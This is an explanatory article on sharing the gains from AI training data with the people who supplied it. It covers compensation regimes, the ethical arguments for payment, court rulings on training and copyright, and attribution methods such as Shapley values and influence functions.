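# Sharing the Gains from AI Training Data: Benefit-Sharing Regimes and Public Acceptance of AI

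## What does benefit-sharing mean for AI training data?

A benefit-sharing regime is a standing set of rules that passes part of the gains from using a resource to those who supplied it. Countries have agreed on such rules for the plants and microbes that foreign laboratories study. Songwriters have long had them for music that other people perform, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly sum from a fund built on oil revenue. AI training data has no comparable arrangement. Companies train models on text, images, music, code and personal information from a very large number of people, and pay few of them. A data contributor is anyone whose work, writing, behaviour or personal information a developer uses to train an AI model.

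Policy debate continues over whether data contributors should get a share of the gains from AI, and how it could reach them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which examines AI training, drew on an inquiry that received more than 10,000 public comments. People on both sides tend to confuse whether payment would make advanced AI more rightful with whether it would make the public more willing to accept it, though payment could do one without the other.

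### How training uses data

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. To train the model, a developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and then adjusts the weights very slightly to make the correct token more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a Jane Austen sentence that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" a little more probable after "There are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket passage that begins "There are few sights" shifts the same weights a little towards "sights". After a great many of these adjustments, the weights hold patterns of English shaped by both books and everything else in the training data. Developers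 train image and music generators on the same general principle.

AI models can train on trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens made up of web text, code, scientific material, books, and synthetic data, which other AI models wrote. Synthetic data draws on human writing indirectly, so the original contributors are even harder to trace. Training may use each document only once, as in the smaller run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes, where about 80 per cent of the data came from the web.

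*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no pattern to generalise from, so the models could predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, one model the paper mentions, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. A post of 1,000 tokens, around 750 words, would get two bits on average, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions. DeepSeek's model is much larger relative to its data, and the same rate would give the post about 175 bits, enough for about twenty letters. These figures are rough, since the rate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They also cover only storage. A post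 can help shape a general pattern, such as how tenants complain about landlords, without the model keeping any of its words, and that contribution is hard to measure.

There are some large exceptions to this average. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) defines memorization as the storage of a piece of training data, in some form, in a model's weights, and reports that some models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text. Researchers recovered the entire first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released. Google had told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, which the Harry Potter result shows is false as a general claim. OpenAI's position, that memorization happens but is rare and unintended, is easier to defend. Repetition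 in the training data is one known cause of memorization, so a widely copied book is more likely than an obscure blog to leave a detectable trace. A regime that paid only for traceable copies would therefore favour authors who are already famous.

Once training ends, the developer has a file of weights and can run it for any number of users without going back to the data, whereas a radio station needs a song every time it plays it. Developers can also share the file. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, and when Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further into their own products. Someone whose writing Meta used has therefore contributed to companies that they, and perhaps their publisher, never dealt with. A contributor who objects after training has little to withhold from the existing model, but contributors keep some leverage because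 developers want fresh data for the next model and some AI products fetch live web pages to answer questions.

### Who the data contributors are

The most visible group is professional creators, such as novelists, illustrators, musicians and journalists, who live by selling their work. Publishers, record labels and picture libraries often hold the rights to that work, and money tends to go to the rightsholder without reaching the creator. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed deals for AI training data and found only six that mention sharing revenue with the people who produced it. Most of the deals disclose no price, so private arrangements may pay creators better than the public ones, though nothing in the public record suggests that they do.

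A far larger group consists of people who post online or simply use a service. Reddit, a discussion site whose volunteers write the content, had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024, according to Jia and colleagues. It passed none of this to the writers, who had clicked through terms that gave the company broad rights of reuse. Some people contribute information about themselves without writing anything. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the example of neural recordings. One person's brain patterns cannot support an AI system, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable one. Data from nearly every ordinary contributor is likewise worth close to nothing alone and a great deal in bulk.

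When a community holds knowledge in common, it is hard to identify individual contributors. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, describe a "digital commons" of wikis, forums, open-source code and freely licensed images that many people build and maintain together. They argue that individual data rights and copyright licensing fit this material poorly. A Wikipedia article may have hundreds of editors, all of whom gave their work away on purpose. One of their proposals is for developers to contribute in kind by adding high-quality data to the commons. Indigenous communities also hold traditional knowledge collectively, but many never chose to make it public.

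Finally, there are hired data workers, who write and grade examples for pay and can be highly qualified. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites Mercor, a startup that connects AI laboratories with experts in various fields and was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $10 billion. These workers have a contract with an employer or client and agreed pay, so any grievances they have belong to labour law. The regimes below are for people who had no such contract.

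The groups overlap a good deal. A staff journalist is a professional creator whose employer probably owns the articles, and the same journalist may also post on Reddit and edit Wikipedia. A regime that pays people for one of these roles can leave them unpaid for the other two.

### Three families of regime

Access and benefit-sharing, or ABS, is the rule in biodiversity law that users of genetic resources need permission and must share the benefits with the provider. Its main instrument is the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, a treaty adopted in 2010. A company that wants to study a plant's genes must first obtain the "prior informed consent" of the country that provides it, unless that country has waived the requirement. The two sides then agree on "mutually agreed terms", which can cover money, other benefits such as shared technology,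 and what happens if a third party later uses the material or the purpose changes. Benefits go to the state, and to indigenous and local communities where they hold the resource or the knowledge about it. Members must also consider a global mechanism for cases in which nobody can obtain consent, with the proceeds going to conservation worldwide. Training data that developers have already collected looks more like those cases than like a plant whose provider can still be asked for consent.

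Collective licences and levies come from copyright. A collecting society licenses many rightsholders' works together, collects the fees and distributes them, as ASCAP does in the United States for performances of songs. It usually sells a blanket licence, which covers its whole repertoire for one fee, and divides the money by a formula called the distribution key. Joining is normally voluntary, but some countries allow extended collective licences, which by law also cover rightsholders who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. A levy requires no licence. The law puts a compulsory payment on a product or activity, and the money goes to rightsholders or to a fund. Many European countries have a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films at home.

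A data dividend is a regular payment to the public, or to all users of a service, from the profits that companies make with data. Alaska's oil fund is the obvious model. Because the scheme pays people as residents or users, it needs no register of works or who wrote them. It would reach people whom no collecting society represents, such as someone who has written a thousand restaurant reviews. But it would pay that reviewer the same amount as a novelist whose books trained the model, or someone who has never written anything online.

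Four features separate these regimes: who pays, who receives the money, what sets the size of each share, and whether the user needs permission.

| Regime | Who pays | Who receives | Basis of the share | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | The company or institute using the genetic resource | The providing state; indigenous and local communities | Terms that the parties negotiate case by case | Needed before access |
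| Collective licence | The user of the works, such as a broadcaster | Rightsholders in the society, plus non-members under an extended licence | A distribution key, often tied to recorded use | Given through the society; opt-out under an extended licence |
| Levy | Makers or sellers of the product, or those who carry on the activity | Rightsholders or a fund | A rate in law, then a distribution key | Not needed |
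| Data dividend | Companies that profit from data | The public, or all users of a service | Usually an equal sum per head | Not needed |

Whether a regime requires permission, shown in the last column, strongly affects the other columns. A regime that requires permission can cover only contributors who can be identified or who have an organisation to represent them, because there must be someone to ask. A regime that does not require permission can pay everyone else too, but contributors cannot refuse. Whether the law already requires permission for training is still in dispute.

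### Transaction costs, legitimacy and fairness

Transaction cost is the cost of finding, negotiating with, paying and monitoring the parties to a deal, apart from the payment itself. It is a particular problem for training data because there are many parties and each one's share is small. If a regime spends a dollar on identifying and paying someone, on top of that person's fifty-cent share, two-thirds of its money goes to administration.

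Developers and rightsholders gave the U.S. Copyright Office opposite accounts of how high these costs are. Meta argued that developers could never locate the owners of casual writing such as internet reviews, let alone negotiate with each of them, and that even collective licensing would be a huge administrative burden. The investment firm a16z warned of royalties of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is a separate objection from the cost of finding owners. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, replied that licences for large amounts of content are already available. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rightsholders, called licensing an ordinary cost of business and added that excusing developers because they copy so much would reward them for copying more. All four have money at stake. Meta and Getty could both be right, since a picture library can license millions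 of images in one contract and nobody can do that for internet reviews.

Legitimacy also has two meanings that people easily confuse. An institution or technology has descriptive legitimacy if people regard it as rightful and accept it, and normative legitimacy if it is in fact rightful, whatever people think. Suppose a survey found that most Reddit users were content with the company's data sales. The sales would then have descriptive legitimacy. But if users were content because they had never read the terms and had no idea what the company was earning, a critic could reasonably answer that their acceptance does not make the sales rightful. A better survey would not settle the disagreement, because it would measure whether users accept the sales, while the critic disputes whether the sales are rightful.

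Arguments over rightfulness are often about fairness, which divides in a similar way. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, while procedural fairness concerns how that is decided, including whether those affected had a say, whether the same rules bind everyone, and whether decisions can be appealed. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers both in the Nagoya Protocol, which requires a fair and equitable sharing of benefits and, in a separate article, "fair and non-arbitrary rules and procedures" for access. A regime can achieve one without the other. A collecting society might pay photographers generously under a formula that its largest members set in private, or let every photographer vote and end up with a formula that leaves most of them nothing. If Reddit now paid each of its writers, the distribution would improve, even though nobody had asked them.

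Levies and data dividends don't require contributors' permission, so any procedural fairness they have must come from the legislature that sets them up. ABS and voluntary licences can be based on the provider's consent, but for work by a Reddit user or a staff journalist, the company that holds the rights usually gives that consent.

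## Why might data contributors be owed a share?

People give several reasons why developers should pay data contributors, and the choice of reason matters because each would mean paying different people. Some say that contributors did part of the work. Others say that developers enriched themselves at contributors' expense, or that anyone who draws on a commons should help maintain it. Some also have the practical worry that people will stop producing new work if nobody pays for it.

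### Payment for work done

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour, and Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, trace one justification of copyright to him. By the same reasoning, if people deserve a share of what their work helps to produce, and a model's abilities come partly from the work in its training data, then contributors deserve part of what the model earns.

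Critics reply that learning from a work is not taking it. A novelist learns from hundreds of other novels and owes their authors nothing beyond the price of the books. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey defended a version of this view in *Fair Learning* (2021), arguing that a machine learning system often uses a work for a new purpose, even though it leaves the work unchanged. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing AI-written books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

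Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, answers that a right to learn would not include a right to make money from the learning at other people's expense. That can't be quite right as it stands, since novelists make money from what they learned and take readers from one another. The difference in scale is a better reply. A schoolchild who learns to write well becomes one more writer, who may need years to finish a book, while a model can write for millions of people at once. Judge Vince Chhabria made this point against Alsup's comparison two days later, in a case against Meta. The argument supports the claims of people whose market a model can flood, such as illustrators and copywriters, but does little for someone who posts hiking photos for friends.

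Another objection is that each item adds almost nothing. Suppose a developer set aside $1 billion for the writers behind 15 trillion tokens of training data and paid the same for every token. A 1,000-token post would earn about seven cents, and a novel of 100,000 words about nine dollars. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), mocked the idea that mixing your labour with something gives you a claim to it. If you spill a can of tomato juice into the sea, you lose the juice and don't gain the sea. Contributors are in a slightly better position, because the developer did the mixing. A small share can also still be owed, as a person with one share in an oil company is owed the dividend on it. Transaction costs may well make a seven-cent payment not worth sending, but the contributor could still have a claim to it.

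The appeal to labour leaves out people who contributed data without doing any work, such as those whose phones recorded their movements or whose hospitals kept their brain scans. For neural recordings, *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* suggests moving away from ownership and copyright towards stewardship and collective governance. The appeal is also harder to apply to employees, because their wages may already have paid them for their contribution. One software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that her company had paid her to write the code, so the code belonged to the company.

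### Enrichment at someone's expense

Under the private-law principle of unjust enrichment, someone who gains at another person's expense, with no good legal ground for the gain, must give it back. To use this principle against a developer, a contributor would have to show that the developer gained, that the gain came at the contributor's expense, and that no contract or gift justified it. Many people share the intuition behind the principle. *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) quotes a British House of Lords committee that thought it unfair for technology firms to earn vast rewards from rightsholders' data without permission or payment.

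The hard part is showing that the developer gained at the contributor's expense, since a contributor still has the essay after a developer copies it. An unpaid licence fee counts as a loss only if the developer owed one, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Lost customers are better evidence. Pasquale and Sun fear that cheap AI content will push the value of many creative workers' labour below subsistence, and an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator trained on her drawings can point to a real loss. Most people who write restaurant reviews can't show such a loss, and their platform can also cite the terms of service they accepted, which supply a legal ground for the gain even if hardly anyone read them.

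Contributors also gain as users. Someone who answered questions on a forum in 2012 can now ask a chatbot about a tax form, often for free, and if they lost nothing, this is probably worth more than seven cents to them. But people who never wrote anything online get the same chatbot on the same terms, so the benefit can't be payment for contributing.

### Keeping up the commons

A third argument suits material that people gave away on purpose. Anyone who draws heavily on a shared resource should help maintain it, and developers draw heavily on wikis, archives and open collections, so they should give something back. Hollich makes this case on behalf of Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*. She argues that automated downloading on this scale puts unsustainable demand on the infrastructure that keeps the material available.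 Creative Commons is drafting a standard contract for developers who want bulk access to a collection, and plans to start testing it publicly in early 2027. Under such an arrangement, the money or help would go to the archive rather than to individual writers.

Wikipedia's editors chose a licence that lets anyone reuse their text, including companies, so the objection that a gift creates no debt seems right about the text. But giving away an article doesn't entitle every AI company to unlimited use of the servers that deliver it.

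A more radical objection is that the benefit is owed to everyone or to no one. People who write online learned their language from parents and teachers, and their facts from scientists who are mostly dead, so paying only the people who wrote it all down looks arbitrary. This is a strong reason against paying individuals for common knowledge, but it doesn't excuse developers from sharing the gains, because the gains can be shared with everyone. A government can tax AI companies and spend the money on the public, and a data dividend would do much the same.

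### Keeping people writing

The incentive argument holds that models need new human work, that people will make less of it if AI takes their income, and that developers should therefore be required to pay them so that they keep producing it. Pasquale and Sun call AI "parasitic on training data" and warn that a parasite can overwhelm its host. This reasoning fits American copyright law, since the Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights to promote progress.

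Even if every premise of the incentive argument is true, it doesn't show that contributors are owed anything. It gives a reason to fund future work, much as a government might subsidise nurses' training without owing nurses a debt. Paying for a novel from 1995 encourages new novels only if living writers expect the same treatment for their next one. Much of the web also came from people who never expected money, and a small payment is unlikely to change how much they post. So the argument supports paying professionals who are still working, especially in fields such as news, where models constantly need new material. It gives little reason to pay dead authors' estates or former Reddit users.

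### Whether money is enough

All four arguments concern gains, but many contributors also object that nobody asked them. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers) about consent, credit and compensation. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers, and the participants' average age was about 29. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. Such a small sample can't show how common a view is, but hour-long interviews are a good way to learn what people mean by those three terms.

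All 20 wanted compensation. Many of the employees thought their salary covered training while they stayed with the company, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. Almost all wanted to be asked for consent, except for some employees who thought the company owned what they made. Some wanted credit, while others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, or that it should go to their employer. Some did not want their names associated with the model's output. One product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group generated images from his work.

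The same designer didn't much care about training on what he made at his job, but said he "would be mad" if a company used his personal projects to make a profit. Payment probably would not resolve that objection. A software engineer at a large company said that employees there could not really refuse consent. Another engineer felt fairly comfortable because the tools were still weak, but expected to be much more reluctant once they threatened his job prospects. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so he may feel differently now.

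Payment after the fact can sometimes replace consent. States take houses to build roads and pay the owners market value, and most people tolerate this because one stubborn owner could otherwise block the road. The case for AI training is weaker, although a developer that needs millions of works could make the same argument about stubborn authors. A road serves a public purpose, the owner hears about it beforehand, and someone other than the builder can settle a dispute over the price. A developer that copies first and pays after a lawsuit has offered none of this. Payment afterwards works best for people who would have agreed to the price, such as a copywriter who sells product descriptions, but it is a forced sale for people who would have refused, such as a designer with personal projects.

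Consent is also weaker than it sounds. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, imagine a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks, and whose voice a model could then reproduce in hate speech or political endorsements. Nobody can foresee every output, so the actor can't give informed consent to all of them. Withdrawing consent is difficult too, because the data's influence stays in the weights unless the developer retrains the model. Salvaggio therefore asks for control as well, meaning the power to refuse particular uses. At present, people who want to refuse may have to find and complete each company's opt-out process separately.

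Lawmakers can also let one party give permission and another get paid. Belgium did this in 2022 for online platforms and streaming services. Authors and performers there who have signed their exclusive rights over to a producer keep a right to payment, which they cannot waive or transfer. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), the court's adviser thinks that EU law permits this split in principle, though he objected to some details of the Belgian law and said that creators must stay free to allow use without charge. A similar rule for AI training would give a staff journalist money when her publisher sells its archive, but no say in the sale.

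Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, put control of its data first. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language and turned down a company that wanted to buy the data. Te Hiku shares its data and tools under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that Māori benefit from their use. Schools once punished Māori children for speaking the language, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want foreign companies to sell it back to those children's grandchildren. The contributors received no royalty, but they got tools in their own language from an organisation they trusted and could argue with.

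Others would struggle to copy this. Te Hiku's refusal mattered because it held the recordings before any AI company did, and there was little other recorded Māori speech. Even so, in 2022 OpenAI released a speech model, trained on audio from the internet, that could transcribe Māori, and Te Hiku's staff could only protest. Kyi and colleagues note that Monica Boța-Moisin coined the slogan "consent, credit, compensation" in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous communities.

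### What the courts have decided

A contributor's bargaining power depends on what the developer can do without a deal. A contributor can sell permission to train only if the law requires the developer to get it. Otherwise, the contributor can sell only conveniences, such as clean files or early access. Authors, publishers and other rightsholders brought all seven of the cases below, so the rulings do little directly for people whose contribution is a product review or their personal information.

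In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), Judge Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but that downloading pirated books to keep as a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The authors' leverage therefore came from how the company had obtained the books. Under this ruling, a developer can buy one copy of each book, scan it, train on it and owe the author nothing more.

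Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which a federal appeals court decided in September 2026, is better for rightsholders. Ross was building a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, and the drafters took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by its editors. Ross's product generated no text of its own and only returned passages from judges' opinions, which are free for anyone to use. Ross still lost over its use of 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for protection, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose as a would-be direct competitor.

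Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. On the other side, Authors Alliance accuses the court, in the subtitle of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), of doing "a disservice to fair use". A chatbot maker can still argue that its model writes new text, which Ross's did not. The ruling most clearly helps owners of specialised material that a developer wants to replace, such as legal or medical databases. It also strengthens the position of Thomson Reuters, which had trained its own search tool on the headnotes, but not that of the editors who wrote them. Neither American ruling binds courts in the rest of the country.

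**European Union.** The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled in Like Company v. Google, a Hungarian publisher's case over the Gemini chatbot. Its adviser gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he answered them provisionally. In his view, training involves copying, but the EU's exception for text and data mining in principle covers it. That exception lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the right. A publisher that opts out can therefore charge for permission, while companies can copy, without payment, the work of rightsholders who don't know they can opt out.

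Szpunar was harder on chatbots that fetch live articles to answer questions. He would let publishers object when the chatbot gets around measures that block scraping, or when the article is so recognisable in its answer that nobody needs the original. He thought this left publishers in "a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disagrees in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He notes, citing the opinion, that Google's bots collect pages for both its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may vanish from search results and lose most of its readers. Google can use another publisher's article instead. Schrepel's argument is persuasive for Google but less so for AI companies without a search engine, because publishers risk much less by blocking them.

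GEMA, the German collecting society for music, won a case against OpenAI in a Munich court in 2025. According to Hollich's summary, the court held that ChatGPT infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers. The ruling gives real power to owners of works that a model has memorized, often famous ones. Songwriters also had GEMA to sue for them. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, lost his case against LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets, because German courts allow nonprofit research bodies to scrape works for research.

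**United Kingdom.** The High Court reached the opposite conclusion on storage in Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025), finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store copies of the pictures it was trained on. The two courts considered different models and evidence, so both could be right on the facts. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it happened in Britain. This is bad for British photographers, because a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without facing a claim there for either step, unless the model stores their work.

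On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of India's Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while their case continues. He treated training as fair dealing, a list of permitted uses usually narrower than American fair use (Kishor, 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*). Verma argues in *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?* that the judge stretched the provision to fit commercial training. ANI has appealed on similar grounds (Business Standard, 2026, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*), so the order may not last.

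For now the decision leaves Indian publishers with little to sell, and one of the judge's reasons would hurt contributors anywhere. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he thought developing language models would become economically unviable if it required licences from many sources. By that reasoning, a developer that uses the work of ten thousand publishers has a better excuse for not paying than one that uses the work of three. A blanket licence from a single collecting society would remove that excuse, but ANI cannot offer one on its own.

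## How can one contributor's share be measured?

Paying data contributors requires a distribution key, a rule for deciding, for example, how much goes to a novelist and how much to someone who reviews restaurants. The main candidates are an equal split, payment by the volume of data supplied, payment by use in the model's outputs, leave-one-out value and the Shapley value.

### Counting people, words and uses

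An equal split requires only a list of contributors, but it pays the author of forty novels the same as the author of one comment, and anyone listed twice gets double. A data dividend needs no such list because it pays everyone one share, whether or not they contributed.

Payment by volume is almost as easy, because developers already count tokens. The seven cents per post in the previous section was calculated this way. *AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting everyone who contributes to a generative AI product, notes that allocation by volume is simple to run but misses differences in value. A page of boilerplate legal text earns as much as a page of original reporting. Payment by volume also rewards padding, which is easy now that a chatbot can write as many pages as anyone wants.

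Payment by use is closer to how music societies pay for recorded plays. It works reasonably well for AI products that fetch live pages, since the company can log each page. Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, already pays this way. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), its Index programme pays publishers, data providers and independent creators when agents use their work, and sets the amounts by estimating each source's Shapley value.

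Training leaves no such log, so some researchers look for resemblance instead. The EKILA system, for example, compares "fingerprints" from parts of a generated image with the training images. But resemblance doesn't prove influence. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) planted copies of maths problems in a small language model's training data, then tried to trace each problem to its planted copy. One similarity-based method found the copy 90 per cent of the time when the model had memorized the problem, and 94 per cent of the time when it hadn't. The method was matching text, regardless of what the model had learned. If royalties were divided this way, a photographer could be paid because somebody else's picture of the same lighthouse had shaped the model.

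### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A contributor's leave-one-out value is how much worse the model would be without that contributor's data. Write *v* for the value that a set of contributors creates, and *N* for the set of all of them. Contributor *i*'s leave-one-out value is the value of everyone together, minus the value of everyone except *i*:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

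Suppose A, B and C together create 80 units of value. Alone, A and B would each create 60, and C only 10. Any two of them create 70. If any one of them leaves, the value falls from 80 to 70, so each has a leave-one-out value of 10. These values total 30, leaving 50 unassigned.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different approach in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, each getting credit for what they add on arrival. The credit depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

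$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of contributors and *S* is a group that might join before *i*. The bracketed term is what *i* adds to that group, and the fraction is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Three people, for example, can join in six orders.

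| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 10 |

The averages add up to 80, so they account for the full value. The two methods differ because A and B largely duplicate each other. Each is worth 60 alone, but together they are worth only 70, so they have 50 in common. Leave-one-out credits neither with that 50, since the model keeps it if only one of them is removed. The Shapley value splits it, giving A and B 25 each on top of the 10 that each uniquely adds. C duplicates neither of them and gets 10 under both methods.

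Which answer is better depends on why contributors should be paid. Someone who thinks people deserve a share of what their work helped to produce will probably find leave-one-out perverse, because A and B supplied most of the value and get no more than C. A developer who already has data from B and C, and is deciding what to offer A, should care only about the 10 that A's data would add. A contributor's leave-one-out value can also jump when their own data hasn't changed. If B withdrew, A's value would rise from 10 to 60.

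The Shapley value is the only formula with all four of these properties: it divides the whole value, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to someone who never adds anything, and makes a person's shares of two separate pools add up to their share of the combined pool. Contributors can still cheat by submitting duplicates. If A submitted the same data again under another name, A's two identities would together receive about 43, and B's share would drop to about 27.

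*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a formula treats each owner as one player, a company can usually raise its total without copying any data. It can divide its data among several subsidiaries, provided that extra data brings diminishing returns of a fairly common kind. The paper's remedy for this "shell company attack" is to value every item of data separately and then add up each owner's items, so that splitting a company doesn't change its total. This wouldn't stop A's double submission, because the second copy would count as a new item.

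### A royalty based on probability

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turned the Shapley value into a royalty. Suppose that a user asks an image generator for a picture and chooses one. To find out what a group of copyright owners contributed to it, a developer would train a model on that group's data alone and check how probable the same picture is under that model. The value of a set of owners *S* is the logarithm of the probability that their model gives to the chosen content *x*:

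$$v(S) = \log p_S(x)$$

Because of the logarithm, making the picture ten times more probable always adds the same amount, whether the probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in a hundred to one in ten. The comparison can start from a baseline model trained only on public-domain material, so owners get credit only for what they add. Each owner then receives a share of the royalty proportional to their Shapley value, with negative values counted as zero.

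The researchers tested this on three kinds of data. They first trained an image generator on WikiArt, a large collection of paintings, leaving out the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt that they had chosen as the copyrighted data. They then trained it further on different combinations of the four. They did the same with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. For text, they used a language model with 410 million parameters and treated five sources as the owners, including Wikipedia, the code site GitHub and a collection of medical abstracts.

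The largest share generally went to the source that the output most resembled. When the output was a medical abstract, the collection of abstracts scored highest and full medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia made a small positive contribution. Proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them not in English, scored below zero. When a prompt asked for a blend of several painters' styles, the method credited those painters.

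The results were less convincing for outputs to which none of the owners had contributed. When the researchers asked for a DHL logo, the four brands got nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this reassuring, because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so Google and Vodafone would collect royalties on a DHL logo they had nothing to do with. A real scheme would need a minimum level of contribution below which nobody gets paid.

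Computing full Shapley values requires a separate model for every combination of owners. Four owners have 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and each further owner doubles the number. Twenty owners need more than a million models, and thirty need more than a billion. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best with "a handful of owners". They suggest scoring a sample of a day's outputs and scaling up, which reduces the number of calculations but not the number of models. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the number and size of the models by averaging over 64 random orders in which sources could join and using small stand-in models. Twenty sources would then need at most 1,280 small models, which is feasible. This method introduces some random error, and data that helps a small model may help a large one less.

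The royalty shares also don't settle how much of the revenue should go to data. Wang and colleagues let the developer choose, but they also sketch a principled rule that treats the developer as another contributor, without whom the data is worth nothing. Applied to A, B and C, this rule gives the developer about 48 of the 80, A and B about 13 each, and C 5. C's share halves, while A and B lose more than half of theirs because either one's data can largely replace the other's.

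### Estimating influence without retraining

Developers of large language models can't retrain them for every contributor, or even for every large publisher. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), which argues for paying the people who write training data, acknowledges that valuing each sample by retraining is generally intractable because every measurement requires training a new model from scratch. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the results of retraining.

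Many methods for measuring a document's share in a model's answer are versions of the influence function. Each training document pushes the model's weights in some direction. An influence function compares that push with the one that would make a particular answer more likely, and credits the document if the two point in similar directions. An exact calculation must also correct for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. For a model with billions of weights, this correction is far too large to compute, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

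The cost of these estimates is falling. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that scored about six 512-token passages a second for a 110-billion-parameter model, using four GPUs, the chips used to train AI. At that speed, a company with 10,000 such chips would need about 23 days to go through 15 trillion tokens. In a test on a much smaller model, scoring 16 passages took hardly longer than scoring one, so a single pass through the training data could probably cover a reasonable sample of outputs. This is expensive, but the largest developers could afford it.

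Accuracy is the bigger problem. Liu and colleagues tested their software by training existing models a little further on 512 short passages, then repeating the training 50 times with a different passage left out each time. They compared the measured effect of leaving out each passage with the software's estimate. The best correlation was 0.845 for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 0.633 for a model with 7 billion, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Scoring 64 test passages with the larger model took under three minutes on one GPU. These are good results, but the 512 training passages together are only about as long as a short novel.

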